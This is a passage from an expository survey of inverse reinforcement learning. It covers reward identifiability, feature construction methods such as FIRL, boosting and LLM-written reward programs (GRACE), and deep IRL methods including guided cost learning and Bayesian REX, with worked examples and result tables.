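| Turning row, γ = 0.9 | Walled row, γ = 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
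| Turning row, γ = 0.9 | Turning row, γ = 0.5 | 8 | 1 |
| Walled row, γ = 0.9 | Walled row, γ = 0.5 | 9 | 0 |

Two experts in the turning row cannot determine the reward because each is in an odd-numbered cell on every other step, whatever it does, so a bonus for all odd-numbered cells would change neither expert's behaviour. In the walled row, an expert can change this pattern by bumping into the wall, and experts with two different discount factors are enough to determine the reward. Pairing the turning row with the walled row determines the reward least well, because the two environments differ only at the ends. Any potential that is equal in cells 1 and 2 and equal in cells 4 and 5 shapes the reward identically in both.

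In larger examples, Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair reached the required rank of 35. They also recovered the reward, up to a constant, on a 10 by 10 grid from two experts who differed either in how often their moves went astray or in their discount factors.

In practice the learner has to estimate how the environment works, and tiny errors in the estimate can raise the matrix's rank by making dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth, the second-smallest singular value of the big matrix (roughly, its distance from losing another independent equation) must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With two actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the threshold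 is 1.8ε.

When only one expert is available, the learner can use an assumption in place of a second expert. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state. Kang gives the example of a well-known study of bus maintenance, which treats the cost of replacing an engine as part of the model and estimates only the other rewards. In the world of five states and two actions, this assumption fixes five of the ten rewards, the same number that the policy leaves undetermined. Kang calls it a normalisation because it rules out no policy. But the learner recovers the expert's actual reward only if the fixed values are right, and otherwise gets a shaped version of it.

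Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also be enough. The test for this is the same as the test for two discount factors in one environment, so the assumption is enough in the walled row but not in the turning row.

### Rewards for things the expert cannot change

Some parts of a reward never affect behaviour. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes by itself. Adding points for sunshine to the reward raises the expected total by the same amount whatever the expert does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains a variable like this, the full reward cannot be identified from any number of experts, even if the weather follows different patterns in different experts' environments. In their simulation of a windy grid with 400 states, adding experts helped only up to the fourth.

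Their other example is a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The state is the firm's capital and its productivity, which fluctuates by itself. Each takes 20 values, so there are 400 states, and the required rank is 799. Two firms with differently volatile productivity gave a rank of only 552.

A variable that the expert cannot change may still matter in combination with one that it can change. The expert in the laptop example takes the long way around only when the cup is full. This choice of route shows how much the expert minds carrying a full cup past a laptop. It does not show whether the expert likes full cups in general, but a robot that only chooses routes does not need that information.

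### A short list of features or a long one

Knowing the features can remove the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues add the feature equations to their matrix and find that, with d linearly independent features, the required rank is 2n + d, or 2n + d − 1 if some weighted sum of the features is constant. For the investing firms, they used three features: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The rank rose to 803 (2 × 400 + 3), so the behaviour determined all three weights exactly.

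Even a single expert may then be enough. The weights are identifiable if no weighted sum of the features, other than zero, is itself a potential shaping term. In the world of five states and two actions, the learner has ten equations,

w·φ(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

and 5 + d unknowns. With two features there are seven unknowns, and the three spare equations provide a check, since a wrong list of features will usually violate them. The robot that measured only route length had a spare equation too, and the expert's clear preference for B over C violated it.

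With five features, there are ten equations and ten unknowns. Unless the features overlap with each other or with potential shaping, exactly one set of weights fits each possible policy perfectly, even if all five features are wrong.

The three routes are a small example of this. Suppose the robot counts turns instead of seconds near the laptop, and that routes A and C have one turn each while B, which goes around the laptop, has three. The log-ratios are still 2 and 8, which now give weights of −1 per metre and +4 per turn. These are the only weights on these two features that reproduce the expert's choices exactly, even though the expert does not care about turns.

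At the other extreme, a list with a separate feature for each state-action pair is certain to represent the true reward, but it gives fifteen unknowns for ten equations, so five numbers are free again. Adding enough features to be sure of including the true reward may therefore leave it undetermined, while a short list can make the reward identifiable but exclude the true one. Identifiability theorems for features assume that the list is right, so their guarantees don't hold if a feature is missing.

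More data does not help with this either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a given list of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. They measure the error only in directions that affect the fit, so it excludes differences in the weights that behaviour cannot reveal. The result also holds when no weighting of the listed features gives the true reward, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting weights for that list. The robot that measured only length would therefore approach its false weight at the same rate.

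### The same reward from different features

If the learner has to find the features itself, a further ambiguity appears, and it remains even if someone tells the learner the entire reward function. Let M be any invertible matrix, and replace the features φ by the mixtures Mφ. Then

(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mφ) = wᵀM⁻¹Mφ = w·φ,

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. The new features with the new weights give the same reward everywhere, so the expert behaves identically and no experiment on the expert can distinguish the two descriptions.

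In the routes example, we can keep "seconds" as one feature and replace "metres" with "metres plus five times the seconds". The weights then change from −1 and −4 to −1 and +1, because −(m + 5s) + s = −m − 4s. The weight on time near the laptop is now positive, although the expert still dislikes that time just as much. A single weight, or even its sign, therefore means little without the other features.

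Such mixing does not affect a robot that only needs the reward, because M is invertible, so no direction is hidden and the teaching risk is zero. It matters to anyone who wants to read the weights, correct one of them by hand, or reuse a feature for another person's preferences. Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features "does not significantly change the problem considered", which is fair for features that the learner already has. When the features are unknown, the learner has to work out both the expert's reward and how to divide it into parts. Behaviour only partly determines the reward and gives no information about how to divide it.

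### Assumptions that might break the tie

Preferring sparse answers, those with as few nonzero numbers as possible, can help identify the true features when several experts share them. If one expert cares only about metres and another only about seconds, the original features need one nonzero weight per expert. With the mixed features, the expert who cares only about metres needs two, w and −5w, so sparsity favours the original pair. But if every expert cares about both, the sparsest choice is to use two of the experts' own rewards as the features, which are no closer to the true ones. Sparsity also fails to identify the features of a single expert, because the sparsest description of any reward is one feature, the reward itself, with a weight of 1.

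Another idea is to assume there are few features. We can write the rewards of many experts as the columns of a matrix, with one row per state-action pair. If all the rewards are weighted sums of the same d features, the matrix has rank at most d. Enough varied experts would then reveal which rewards the features can produce, but not the features themselves, because different sets of d features can produce the same rewards.

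Even this requires knowing each expert's reward, and potential shaping can prevent us from recovering it from behaviour. If the experts share an environment and a discount factor, adding a shaping term to one of the features changes each expert's reward by a multiple of that term. All the experts behave as before, and the rank bound of d still holds. So assuming that there are few features cannot replace observing experts in different environments or with different discount factors.

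In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for a low-rank reward matrix for a single expert whose weights change over time. Each column of the matrix is the reward at one time step. Among the matrices that fit the expert's behaviour, they seek the one with the lowest rank. Since minimising rank is hard, they minimise the sum of the singular values, a standard substitute.

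Shehab and colleagues tested this on a 5 by 5 grid with 50 time steps, where the expert's interest in a home cell and a water cell drifted at random. The recovered features looked like the true ones, and cleaner than those from an earlier method. However, infinitely many sets of features fitted equally well, and they chose which set to display by using the true features, which a real learner would not know.

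Another sparsity assumption is that the reward rarely changes over time. Given the expert's exact policy, an algorithm based on this assumption finds the smallest number of reward changes that fits the policy. It recovered all five changes in each of ten test cases. Given recorded trajectories instead, it needed eight million to do as well, and with 200,000 it found only about one change out of five.

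The learner may also be able to choose what the expert faces. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that can set up any environment on a fixed set of states and watch an optimal expert act in it. The reward depends only on the state, and the method has two stages:

1. The learner pairs up the states and lets the expert choose, within each pair, where to stay. The winners go on to the next round until the best state is left. A similar knockout finds the worst state.
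2. In each remaining state, the expert can either stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The learner adjusts α by repeated halving until it finds the point where the expert switches.

At the switching point, the state and the gamble are worth the same. The learner can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. With five states, the learner needs 13 experiments: three to find the best state, three to find the worst, and seven, each halving the remaining range, to place the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the reward's scale and additive constant remain undetermined, and Amin and Singh argue that these are merely a choice of units.

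Few learners have that much control over an expert's surroundings, so Amin and Singh also studied one that can only add walls to a 10 by 10 maze. One cell was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze and a standard rule that prefers sparse rewards, the largest error in any cell's reward stayed above 5, even for the best maze and settings they tried. A greedy strategy does better by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as many.

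These experiments produce one score per state and no features, so they cannot score states outside the set. They also assume that the learner can tell all relevant states apart. A robot that cannot see into the cup might run the same experiment twice, once with a full cup and once with an empty one, and get contradictory answers.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep the whole set of rewards that fit the data instead of choosing one. Their learner makes the decision whose worst result across that set is least bad. For example, to estimate how much better one policy is than another, it finds the largest and smallest differences across the set and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most half the range.

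This guarantee holds only if the set contains the expert's reward. A robot that considers only weighted sums of metres and turns has just one reward in its set, −1 per metre and +4 per turn. The range therefore has zero width in every building, and the robot would estimate its worst-case error as zero even while going out of its way to make extra turns.

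## Building features out of simpler ones

The robot that counted metres and turns reproduced the expert's choices exactly, even though its list of features was wrong. A learner can start from simple measurements and search for combinations that explain what the expert does, instead of relying on a fixed list.

Suppose the robot can now detect whether the cup is full, using a sensor in its gripper, and whether the laptop is near, using its camera. The expert loses 4 points for every second near the laptop with a full cup, and nothing otherwise. No weighted sum of "near" and "full" can represent this, because being near the laptop would change the sum by the same amount whether the cup was full or empty. The conjunction "near and full", which equals 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise, represents the reward with a single weight of −4.

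The hard part is finding the right conjunction. Each simple feature can appear in it, appear negated, or be left out, so M simple features give 3ᴹ possible conjunctions. With 31 simple features, as in one of the driving tests below, there are about 600 trillion.

### Splitting states with logical tests

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid going through all the combinations. Their algorithm, FIRL, alternates between two steps:

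1. It gives every state its own reward, on the condition that each demonstrated action is the best one available. Among the rewards that meet this condition, it chooses one that is as close as possible to constant within each of the current features.
2. It fits a decision tree to these rewards. Each branching point tests one simple feature, and the tree uses the tests that best separate high rewards from low ones. The tests on the way to a leaf form a conjunction, and the leaves become the features for the next round.

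If the demonstrations require different rewards for two states in the same leaf, the next tree can split that leaf. If two leaves end up with the same reward, the next tree can merge them by dropping the test that separated them. In the laptop example, the first step has to lower the reward near the laptop when the cup is full, because otherwise the expert's detours would be mistakes. The tree might then test whether the cup is full and, if it is, whether the laptop is near.

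The learner needs a model of the environment, demonstrations of optimal behaviour, and a list of simple features that includes everything relevant. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the learned reward carries over to any new environment where the simple features are defined.

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts. The "lawful" driver avoids speeding in the right-hand lane, and the "outlaw" avoids speeding near police cars, so both rules are conjunctions. The table shows how well several methods imitated the lawful driver on a new stretch of road.

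| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosting, starting from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Boosting, starting from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| The same method without boosting | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
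| Random baseline | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

FIRL predicts individual actions only slightly better than the best boosted version, but its feature expectations are three and a half times closer to the expert's. The boosted driver matches the expert's average speed to three decimal places but still sometimes speeds in the right-hand lane, the one thing the lawful driver avoids. Average speed can't show whether a learner has picked up this rule, because the rule depends on both speed and lane.

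### Learning features from a planner's mistakes

The boosting method in that table comes from Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. It works with costs, which are negative rewards, and builds each new feature from the difference between the expert's path and the path a planner would choose:

1. Fit weights to the current features so that the expert's path is cheaper than the alternatives by a margin.
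2. Find the cheapest path under those weights, after taking a little off the cost of every cell the expert did not visit. This makes the planner leave the expert's path unless that path is clearly cheaper.
3. Train a classifier to tell the cells on the planner's path from the cells on the expert's path, using the original measurements.
4. Run the classifier on every cell of every map, add its output as a new feature, and start again.

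With each new feature, the fitted cost can rise where the planner goes wrong and fall where the expert goes. Because the classifier uses measurements rather than particular cells, the correction also applies to places neither path visited.

In one test, people drew routes on an overhead photograph, and the learner's only starting features were the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. A weighted sum of these gave nearly the same cost everywhere, so the planner went in straight lines. The first boosted feature was largely a road detector, and the boosted planner did much better on a new area. It even beat a weighted sum that also included features engineered by hand for these images. In another test, Ratliff and colleagues used 301 short stretches from an operator's drive of a large off-road robot. Starting from the robot's existing features, boosting needed only a few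 rounds to beat a cost function that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests.

Boosting made almost no difference on the highway because it adds features without removing any, and the many irrelevant original features overwhelmed the fit. Levine and colleagues also tried starting boosting from a single feature, the lowest speed, because they knew the other methods wrongly drove at that speed. This helped, but a learner would not normally have that knowledge. They attribute boosting's weak results to its comparing only two paths at a time, while FIRL's first step considers every state. These results are compatible with those of Ratliff and colleagues, who started with measurements that were nearly all useful but too simple. On the highway, the learner also had to work out which measurements to ignore.

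### A preference for few combinations

FIRL's tree puts every state in exactly one leaf, which can produce more features than the reward needs. For the robot carrying the cup, the tree needs three leaves (empty; full and far; full and near), although the first two have the same reward. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) lets conjunctions overlap and uses a prior, a probability assigned before seeing any data, to keep their number down.

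The prior sets three kinds of on-off switch. One decides whether a simple feature is used at all, another whether it appears in a given conjunction, and the third whether it is negated there. The number of conjunctions is not fixed. The prior goes through the simple features in turn, and each one tends to join conjunctions that already contain many others. The m-th simple feature also starts α/m new conjunctions on average, where α is a number the user chooses. For M simple features, the expected total is therefore

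α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M).

Doubling the number of simple features from 31 to 62 squares the number of possible conjunctions, but at α = 1 it raises the expected number only from about 4.0 to about 4.7.

The algorithm then makes many small random changes to the switches and weights. It tends to keep changes that make the demonstrations more probable or that lead to settings with higher prior probability, and it averages the reward function over the whole run. Testing each change requires recomputing the optimal behaviour, so the search takes a lot of computation.

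Choi and Kim tested this on a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward in a cell was 1 if the cell was within 3 cells of an object of the first colour and within 2 of an object of the second, −2 if it met only the first condition, and 0 otherwise. Their method found 4 features, compared with 21 for FIRL, and the rewards it learned led to better policies. The advantage remained when the expert acted at random a fifth of the time. This is expected because FIRL treats every demonstrated action as optimal, while Choi and Kim's behaviour model allows for mistakes.

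The four features are not quite right, because two of them depend on a third colour that has no effect on the true reward. Where the third colour is within 9 cells, the learned weights add up to 8.6 for good cells and −18.8 for bad ones, close to the true ratio of 1 to −2. Farther away, the totals are 9.1 and −11.0, so the penalty is too small. Presumably few cells were that far from the third colour, so the demonstrations contained little to correct the error.

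On real data the gain was modest. From 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, the method predicted 86.3% of turns and 48.7% of the distance driven. A Bayesian method with the same behaviour model but only the simple features reached 85.0% and 46.9%. Six of the nine learned features involved a single simple feature, such as a hard left turn, which carried the largest penalty. The most complex one penalised turns on a highway, except for a soft right onto an exit ramp. Combining features helps only as much as the expert's preferences depend on combinations, which was apparently not much for these drivers.

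### Polynomial features

Conjunctions suit yes-or-no measurements, but a pole's angle or a robot's position varies continuously. Baimukashev and colleagues use the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products as candidate features. With d state variables, there are d + d(d+1)/2 candidates. A cart balancing a pole has four state variables, which gives 14 candidates.

If the learner matches the expert on these features, the states it visits have the same mean and covariance (the first two moments of the distribution) as the expert's. For a single variable x, the learner matches the averages of x and x², so it also matches the variance, E[x²] − (E[x])². With several variables, matching the averages of their products also matches the covariances, which measure how the variables vary together.

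Two distributions can share these moments and still differ a lot. Suppose x is the robot's sideways distance from the laptop in metres, and the expert always passes exactly 1 metre to the left or right, equally often. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1. If the robot can choose any x, the maximum entropy model that matches these values is a bell curve centred on the laptop, so the robot passes within half a metre of the laptop on 38% of trips. The fitted reward is −x²/2, which is highest at the laptop. Adding x³ as a feature doesn't change the fit, because its average is zero for both distributions. The learner needs x⁴ to represent a reward such as −(x² − 1)², which peaks 1 metre to either side of the laptop, where the expert goes.

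A longer list of candidates makes selection more important. In the maximum entropy model, the log-probability of a trajectory is w·φ(τ) minus a constant, so a feature that matters should help predict a trajectory's probability. Baimukashev and colleagues use the demonstrations to estimate how densely the expert's states cluster around each point. They add up the log-densities along each trajectory, score each candidate feature by how well its own sum along the trajectory predicts that total, and keep the best ones. Maximum entropy IRL then fits the weights.

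The selected features produced good policies on all three control tasks tested. On the cart and pole, the policy learned with them earned 455 points out of 500, compared with 115 using all the candidates and 93 using features picked by hand. On the other two tasks, policies learned with all the candidates earned about as much, but those learned with the selected features matched the expert's distribution of states more closely.

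A later paper, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, partly fixes the scoring's weaknesses. The original version multiplies the probabilities of the states as if they were independent, while the later one uses pairs of consecutive states and extends the candidates to third-order products. A more serious problem is that a feature the expert always avoids does not vary across the demonstrations, so it cannot correlate with anything. For example, if the expert never goes near a laptop, the demonstrations provide no basis for selecting laptop distance. The later version adds trajectories from a half-trained policy and labels them as improbable, which can reveal such a feature if that policy goes where the expert doesn't. Scoring candidates one at a time can still miss two that are informative only together. States can also be common because of physics or the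 starting position, rather than because the expert values them.

The later method used 10 to 20 weights to learn rewards for four simulated walking robots, and the resulting policies outperformed those from two neural-network methods with 609 reward parameters. The reward for one robot, the HalfCheetah, fits on a few lines, and its leading term is forward velocity. Doubling the weight on velocity raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. However, the formula also contains terms that are much harder to relate to running, such as 0.57s₁s₃, the product of two joint or body measurements.

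### Reward programs from a language model

A program can express conjunctions, polynomials, loops and much else, so the space of possible features is far larger, and a search needs good guesses about where to look. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, get these guesses from a language model that writes reward functions as Python code. Earlier systems of this kind needed a task description or access to the true reward, while GRACE works from demonstrations, in three phases:

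1. The language model sees some of the expert's trajectories and writes a first set of reward programs, which should give high values to the expert's states and low values to states reached by a random policy.
2. The programs then evolve. The algorithm picks programs at random, with better ones more likely, and gives the language model their code along with states they scored badly and the rewards they assigned. The model writes a revised version, and only the best programs survive to the next generation.
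3. A reinforcement learning agent trains on the best program. The states it reaches join the negative examples, because they may expose loopholes, and the search resumes.

The quality of a program r is

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_negative[log(1 − D(s))],  D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action under the learner's policy. D acts as an estimate of the probability that a state came from the expert. Raising a state's reward raises D, so a program does well if its rewards separate the expert's states from the negative ones.

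BabyAI is a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels, three of them newly designed so that the language model could not have seen them in training. With eight expert trajectories per level, the programs separated expert states from negative ones perfectly on held-out data. The next table shows how often agents trained on different rewards succeeded. GAIL trains a neural network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

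| BabyAI task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door given its location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
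| Several tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Training on GRACE's programs can work better than training on the true reward because the true reward is given only for success, while the programs also give partial credit for getting closer. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL's network took pictures of the grid as input, while GRACE's programs read an array that already lists each object's type and colour. For these tasks, the array therefore supplied much of what GRACE would otherwise have had to construct as features.

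MuJoCo, a physics simulator, has no labelled objects, only numbers such as joint angles and speeds. Sapora and colleagues added new trajectories ten times per task and used about 2,000 calls to the language model. With GPT-4o, GRACE's average score on Hopper, a one-legged robot, was 2,143, compared with 2,212 for the true reward and 2,056 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. On Ant, GRACE scored 5,707, compared with 6,239 for the true reward and 5,521 for GAIL. On Humanoid, which has the most variables, GRACE scored 5,809, below GAIL's 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model reasons poorly about long arrays of numbers.

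In AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, GRACE learned rewards for setting a timer and for starting and pausing a stopwatch. It used 28 human demonstrations and about 800 negative trajectories from other apps, and again separated them perfectly. But only a fifth of the data was held out, including just five or six demonstrations. Since the negatives came from other apps, a program that only recognised the clock app could have passed much of this test. An optional cleaning step reduces that risk by having the language model move unfinished clock screens to the negatives, but the reward then depends partly on how the model interprets the task.

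*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a similar evolutionary search that produces a better training rule but does not identify what a particular expert cares about. A language model combines general formulas for assigning rewards in methods like GAIL, and the search keeps those that best match the expert's behaviour.

### What readable code guarantees

People can check a reward written as code before they train an agent on it. The reward can still be wrong, and the programs that Sapora and colleagues published show several ways this can happen.

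The program for Hopper penalises negative and positive values of the first measurement, s₀, equally, and so favours zero. The code adds 2·min(0, s₀) and subtracts 2·max(0, s₀), which comes to −2|s₀|. The program's comments are misleading because they describe a "bonus" for negative values.

The timer program looks for digits in the instruction and defaults to 60 seconds if it finds none. If the instruction were to set a timer for half an hour, an agent would get full marks for setting it to one minute. The agent would also get full marks before starting the timer, because the program counts entering the right digits as success.

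A BabyAI program has a subtler flaw. It gives 100 points when the agent faces the target, which ends the task, and otherwise gives 1/(1 + d) points per step at distance d. An agent standing beside the target but facing away gets 0.5 points per step. At the discount factor used in training, 0.999, delaying the final 100 points by one step loses only 0.1 points. The best policy under this reward is to wait beside the target and turn to face it at the last moment. Rewarding changes in distance through potential shaping would have avoided this. The flaw can be found in code with one line of arithmetic, but it would be much harder to spot in a neural network.

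Even a program without such errors can be the wrong reward. In the sorting task, GRACE sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. In the task with two doors, its programs often ignored the order in which the agent opened them. Any program that separates the expert's states from the negatives passes the test, and negatives from a random policy are unlikely to include opening both doors in the wrong order. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a relevant negative example easily fixes these errors, as does treating everything the learner does as negative. But choosing a relevant example requires someone who already knows what the expert wanted.

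The search also depends on the form of the input. A program can compare object codes in an array, but a goal like "navigate to the cat", an example from Sapora and colleagues, is hard to write as code over pixels. They suggest letting programs call ready-made object detectors, or using a small neural network trained on the demonstrations for one component of the reward.

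## Learning features with neural networks

A neural network can supply a whole reward function as well as one component of a program. Its last hidden layer turns each state into a list of numbers, φ_θ(s), and its output is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w·φ_θ(s).

A neural network reward replaces the hand-made features in the standard reward with hidden layers. Training adjusts both θ, the parameters of the hidden layers, and w, the reward weights in the last layer.

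For the robot carrying a cup, a single hidden unit can compute the conjunction "near and full" as max(0, near + full − 1). FIRL searches for this conjunction with a decision tree, while a network, if training goes well, learns it by adjusting the unit's two weights and bias in many small steps until they reach 1, 1 and −1.

### Training on the expert's visits

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Markus Wulfmeier, Peter Ondrúška and Ingmar Posner fit such a network with the maximum entropy model. Write n(s) for the number of times a trajectory τ visits state s. With β = 1, the log-probability of the trajectory is

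log P(τ) = Σₛ n(s) R(s) − log Z.

Raising R(s) slightly increases the first term at the rate n(s). It increases log Z at a rate equal to the average number of visits to s under the model, because each trajectory contributes to Z in proportion to its probability. Averaged over the demonstrations, the slope of the log-probability L with respect to R(s) is therefore N_E(s) − N_L(s), the expert's average visits minus the learner's. The chain rule extends this to the numbers inside the network:

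∂L/∂θ = Σₛ (N_E(s) − N_L(s)) ∂R(s)/∂θ.

Backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, computes the last factor, ∂R(s)/∂w. If the network has only one layer, this factor is the feature list φ(s), and the sum becomes the expert's features minus the model's, which is the rule Ziebart and colleagues used.

In the laptop example, an untrained model spends more time near the laptop than the expert does, so training lowers the rewards of the cells there. Because the same hidden layers compute every cell's reward, training also lowers the rewards of other cells that the network represents similarly. Ideally these are cells near other laptops, but they could be cells near any desk.

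Each round of training has to compute the best noisy policy for the current rewards and then how often that policy is expected to visit each state. This requires a model of the environment and a manageable number of states.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on the grid of coloured objects that Choi and Kim also used, with experts who acted at random 30% of the time. The main nonlinear alternative then was a Gaussian process, which Levine, Popovic and Koltun had used to represent rewards in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). It predicts a state's reward from the rewards of reference states, giving more influence to those with similar features, and it learns how relevant each feature is. The Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it.

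The network did better on a grid where every cell was red or blue. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. Similarity is misleading here, because two patterns that differ in one cell can have opposite rewards. Listing the relevant patterns as conjunctions takes 252 of them, which helps explain why Choi and Kim's method also did poorly. A network can represent this reward with four hidden units that all depend on b, the number of blue cells:

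max(0, b − 3) − 3 max(0, b − 4) + 3 max(0, b − 5) − max(0, b − 6).

This equals 1 at four, −1 at five and 0 for every other count.

In those tests the features were already suitable for the task. Wulfmeier and colleagues also gave a five-layer network only the raw map, showing which object was in each cell, so it had to learn the spatial features too. Its performance approached the earlier results, but only with more demonstrations.

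The method is still in use. *TravSUITE* (2026) uses the same difference in visits to train a cost map for off-road driving, but takes the learner's visits from a path that a planner samples.

### Estimating the normalising sum

A robot arm can follow infinitely many trajectories, so it is impossible to compute Z by going through them. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from M sampled trajectories. If the sampler draws trajectory τⱼ with probability density q(τⱼ), then

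Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

Dividing by q corrects for the sampler drawing some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off if the sampler rarely draws good trajectories. For the three routes past the laptop, 99.7% of Z comes from route B. Suppose a sampler picks B once in a thousand draws and otherwise splits evenly between A and C. A hundred draws will miss B about 90% of the time, and when they do, the estimate of Z will be about 350 times too small.

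The ideal sampler draws trajectories in proportion to exp(R), but R is what the learner is trying to find. Finn and colleagues therefore improve the sampler and the reward together:

1. The robot runs a few trajectories with its current controller.
2. The learner updates the reward, using the demonstrations and all the trajectories so far.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the controller slightly for the new reward, and the cycle repeats.

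The robot's own trajectories replace the model of the environment, and no round has to solve the whole planning problem.

Because a network can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, Finn and colleagues add two penalties, one for rewards that change unevenly over time and one for rewards that fall noticeably during a demonstration. The second suits tasks that consist of reaching a goal, but it also makes it easier to confuse progress with the passing of time. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that tests using only successful, steadily advancing demonstrations cannot reveal this confusion.

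In the main experiment, people guided a real robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. After learning from them, the robot placed a plate in a rack in every trial, while an earlier method with a fixed sampler never succeeded. It poured almonds into a cup successfully in 84.7% of trials, compared with 10% for the earlier method. Without hidden layers in the reward, the success rate for pouring was zero.

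Finn and colleagues had trained these policies together with the reward on the new cup positions. When they instead reused a finished reward to train a policy for a new position, pouring succeeded only 34% of the time. They note that one can keep the policy and discard the reward, but this gives up the main advantage of learning a reward. They also tried to learn rewards directly from pixels and found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed". For pouring, they used visual features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

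*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on this sampling approach. It describes earlier deep methods as needing multiple long demonstrations and many training rounds.

### Pretraining the features

The autoencoder learned its features from a task unrelated to rewards. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) extends this approach with a method called Bayesian REX. A network learns 64 features from 12 demonstrations of an Atari game by training on five tasks at once. It predicts the action between two frames, the next frame, and the number of steps separating two frames. It also reconstructs frames and predicts which of two demonstrations is better.

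The learner then freezes the features and infers only the last layer. Let Φᵢ be the total features of demonstration i. The probability that someone ranks demonstration j above demonstration i is

exp(β w·Φⱼ) / (exp(β w·Φᵢ) + exp(β w·Φⱼ)).

Since the features no longer change, the learner computes each Φᵢ once, and testing new weights takes only a few multiplications. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 plausible sets of weights in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have to train a game-playing agent for more than ten hours to get a single set.

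The speed depends on having rankings as well as demonstrations, and here the rankings for all 66 pairs came from the true game scores. T-REX, an earlier method, trains a single reward network on the same rankings. GAIL received ten demonstrations comparable to the best one, but no rankings. The table gives the average game scores, with Bayesian REX using the average of its plausible rewards.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX | GAIL |
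|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in every game, so its learned rewards generalised beyond the demonstrations. But maximising those rewards was not always safe. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing lasted about 100,000 steps and scored zero points, yet had a higher predicted reward than any of four partly trained players. Better demonstrations tended to be longer, which probably led the learner to reward survival. The problem could be detected from the spread of plausible reward weights, because the least favourable 5% of them gave this policy a very low value.

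In Breakout, the same check wrongly rated a policy that scored 401 points as far riskier than one that never released the ball. Adding one ranked run of each policy corrected both ratings.

The spread also covers only the weights, so it doesn't show whether the frozen features omit something the expert cares about. The choice of pretraining task therefore matters. Brown and colleagues point out that a network can predict the agent's actions from the agent's movements alone. An autoencoder has to reproduce the whole picture, but a small object adds little to its error, even if that object matters most.

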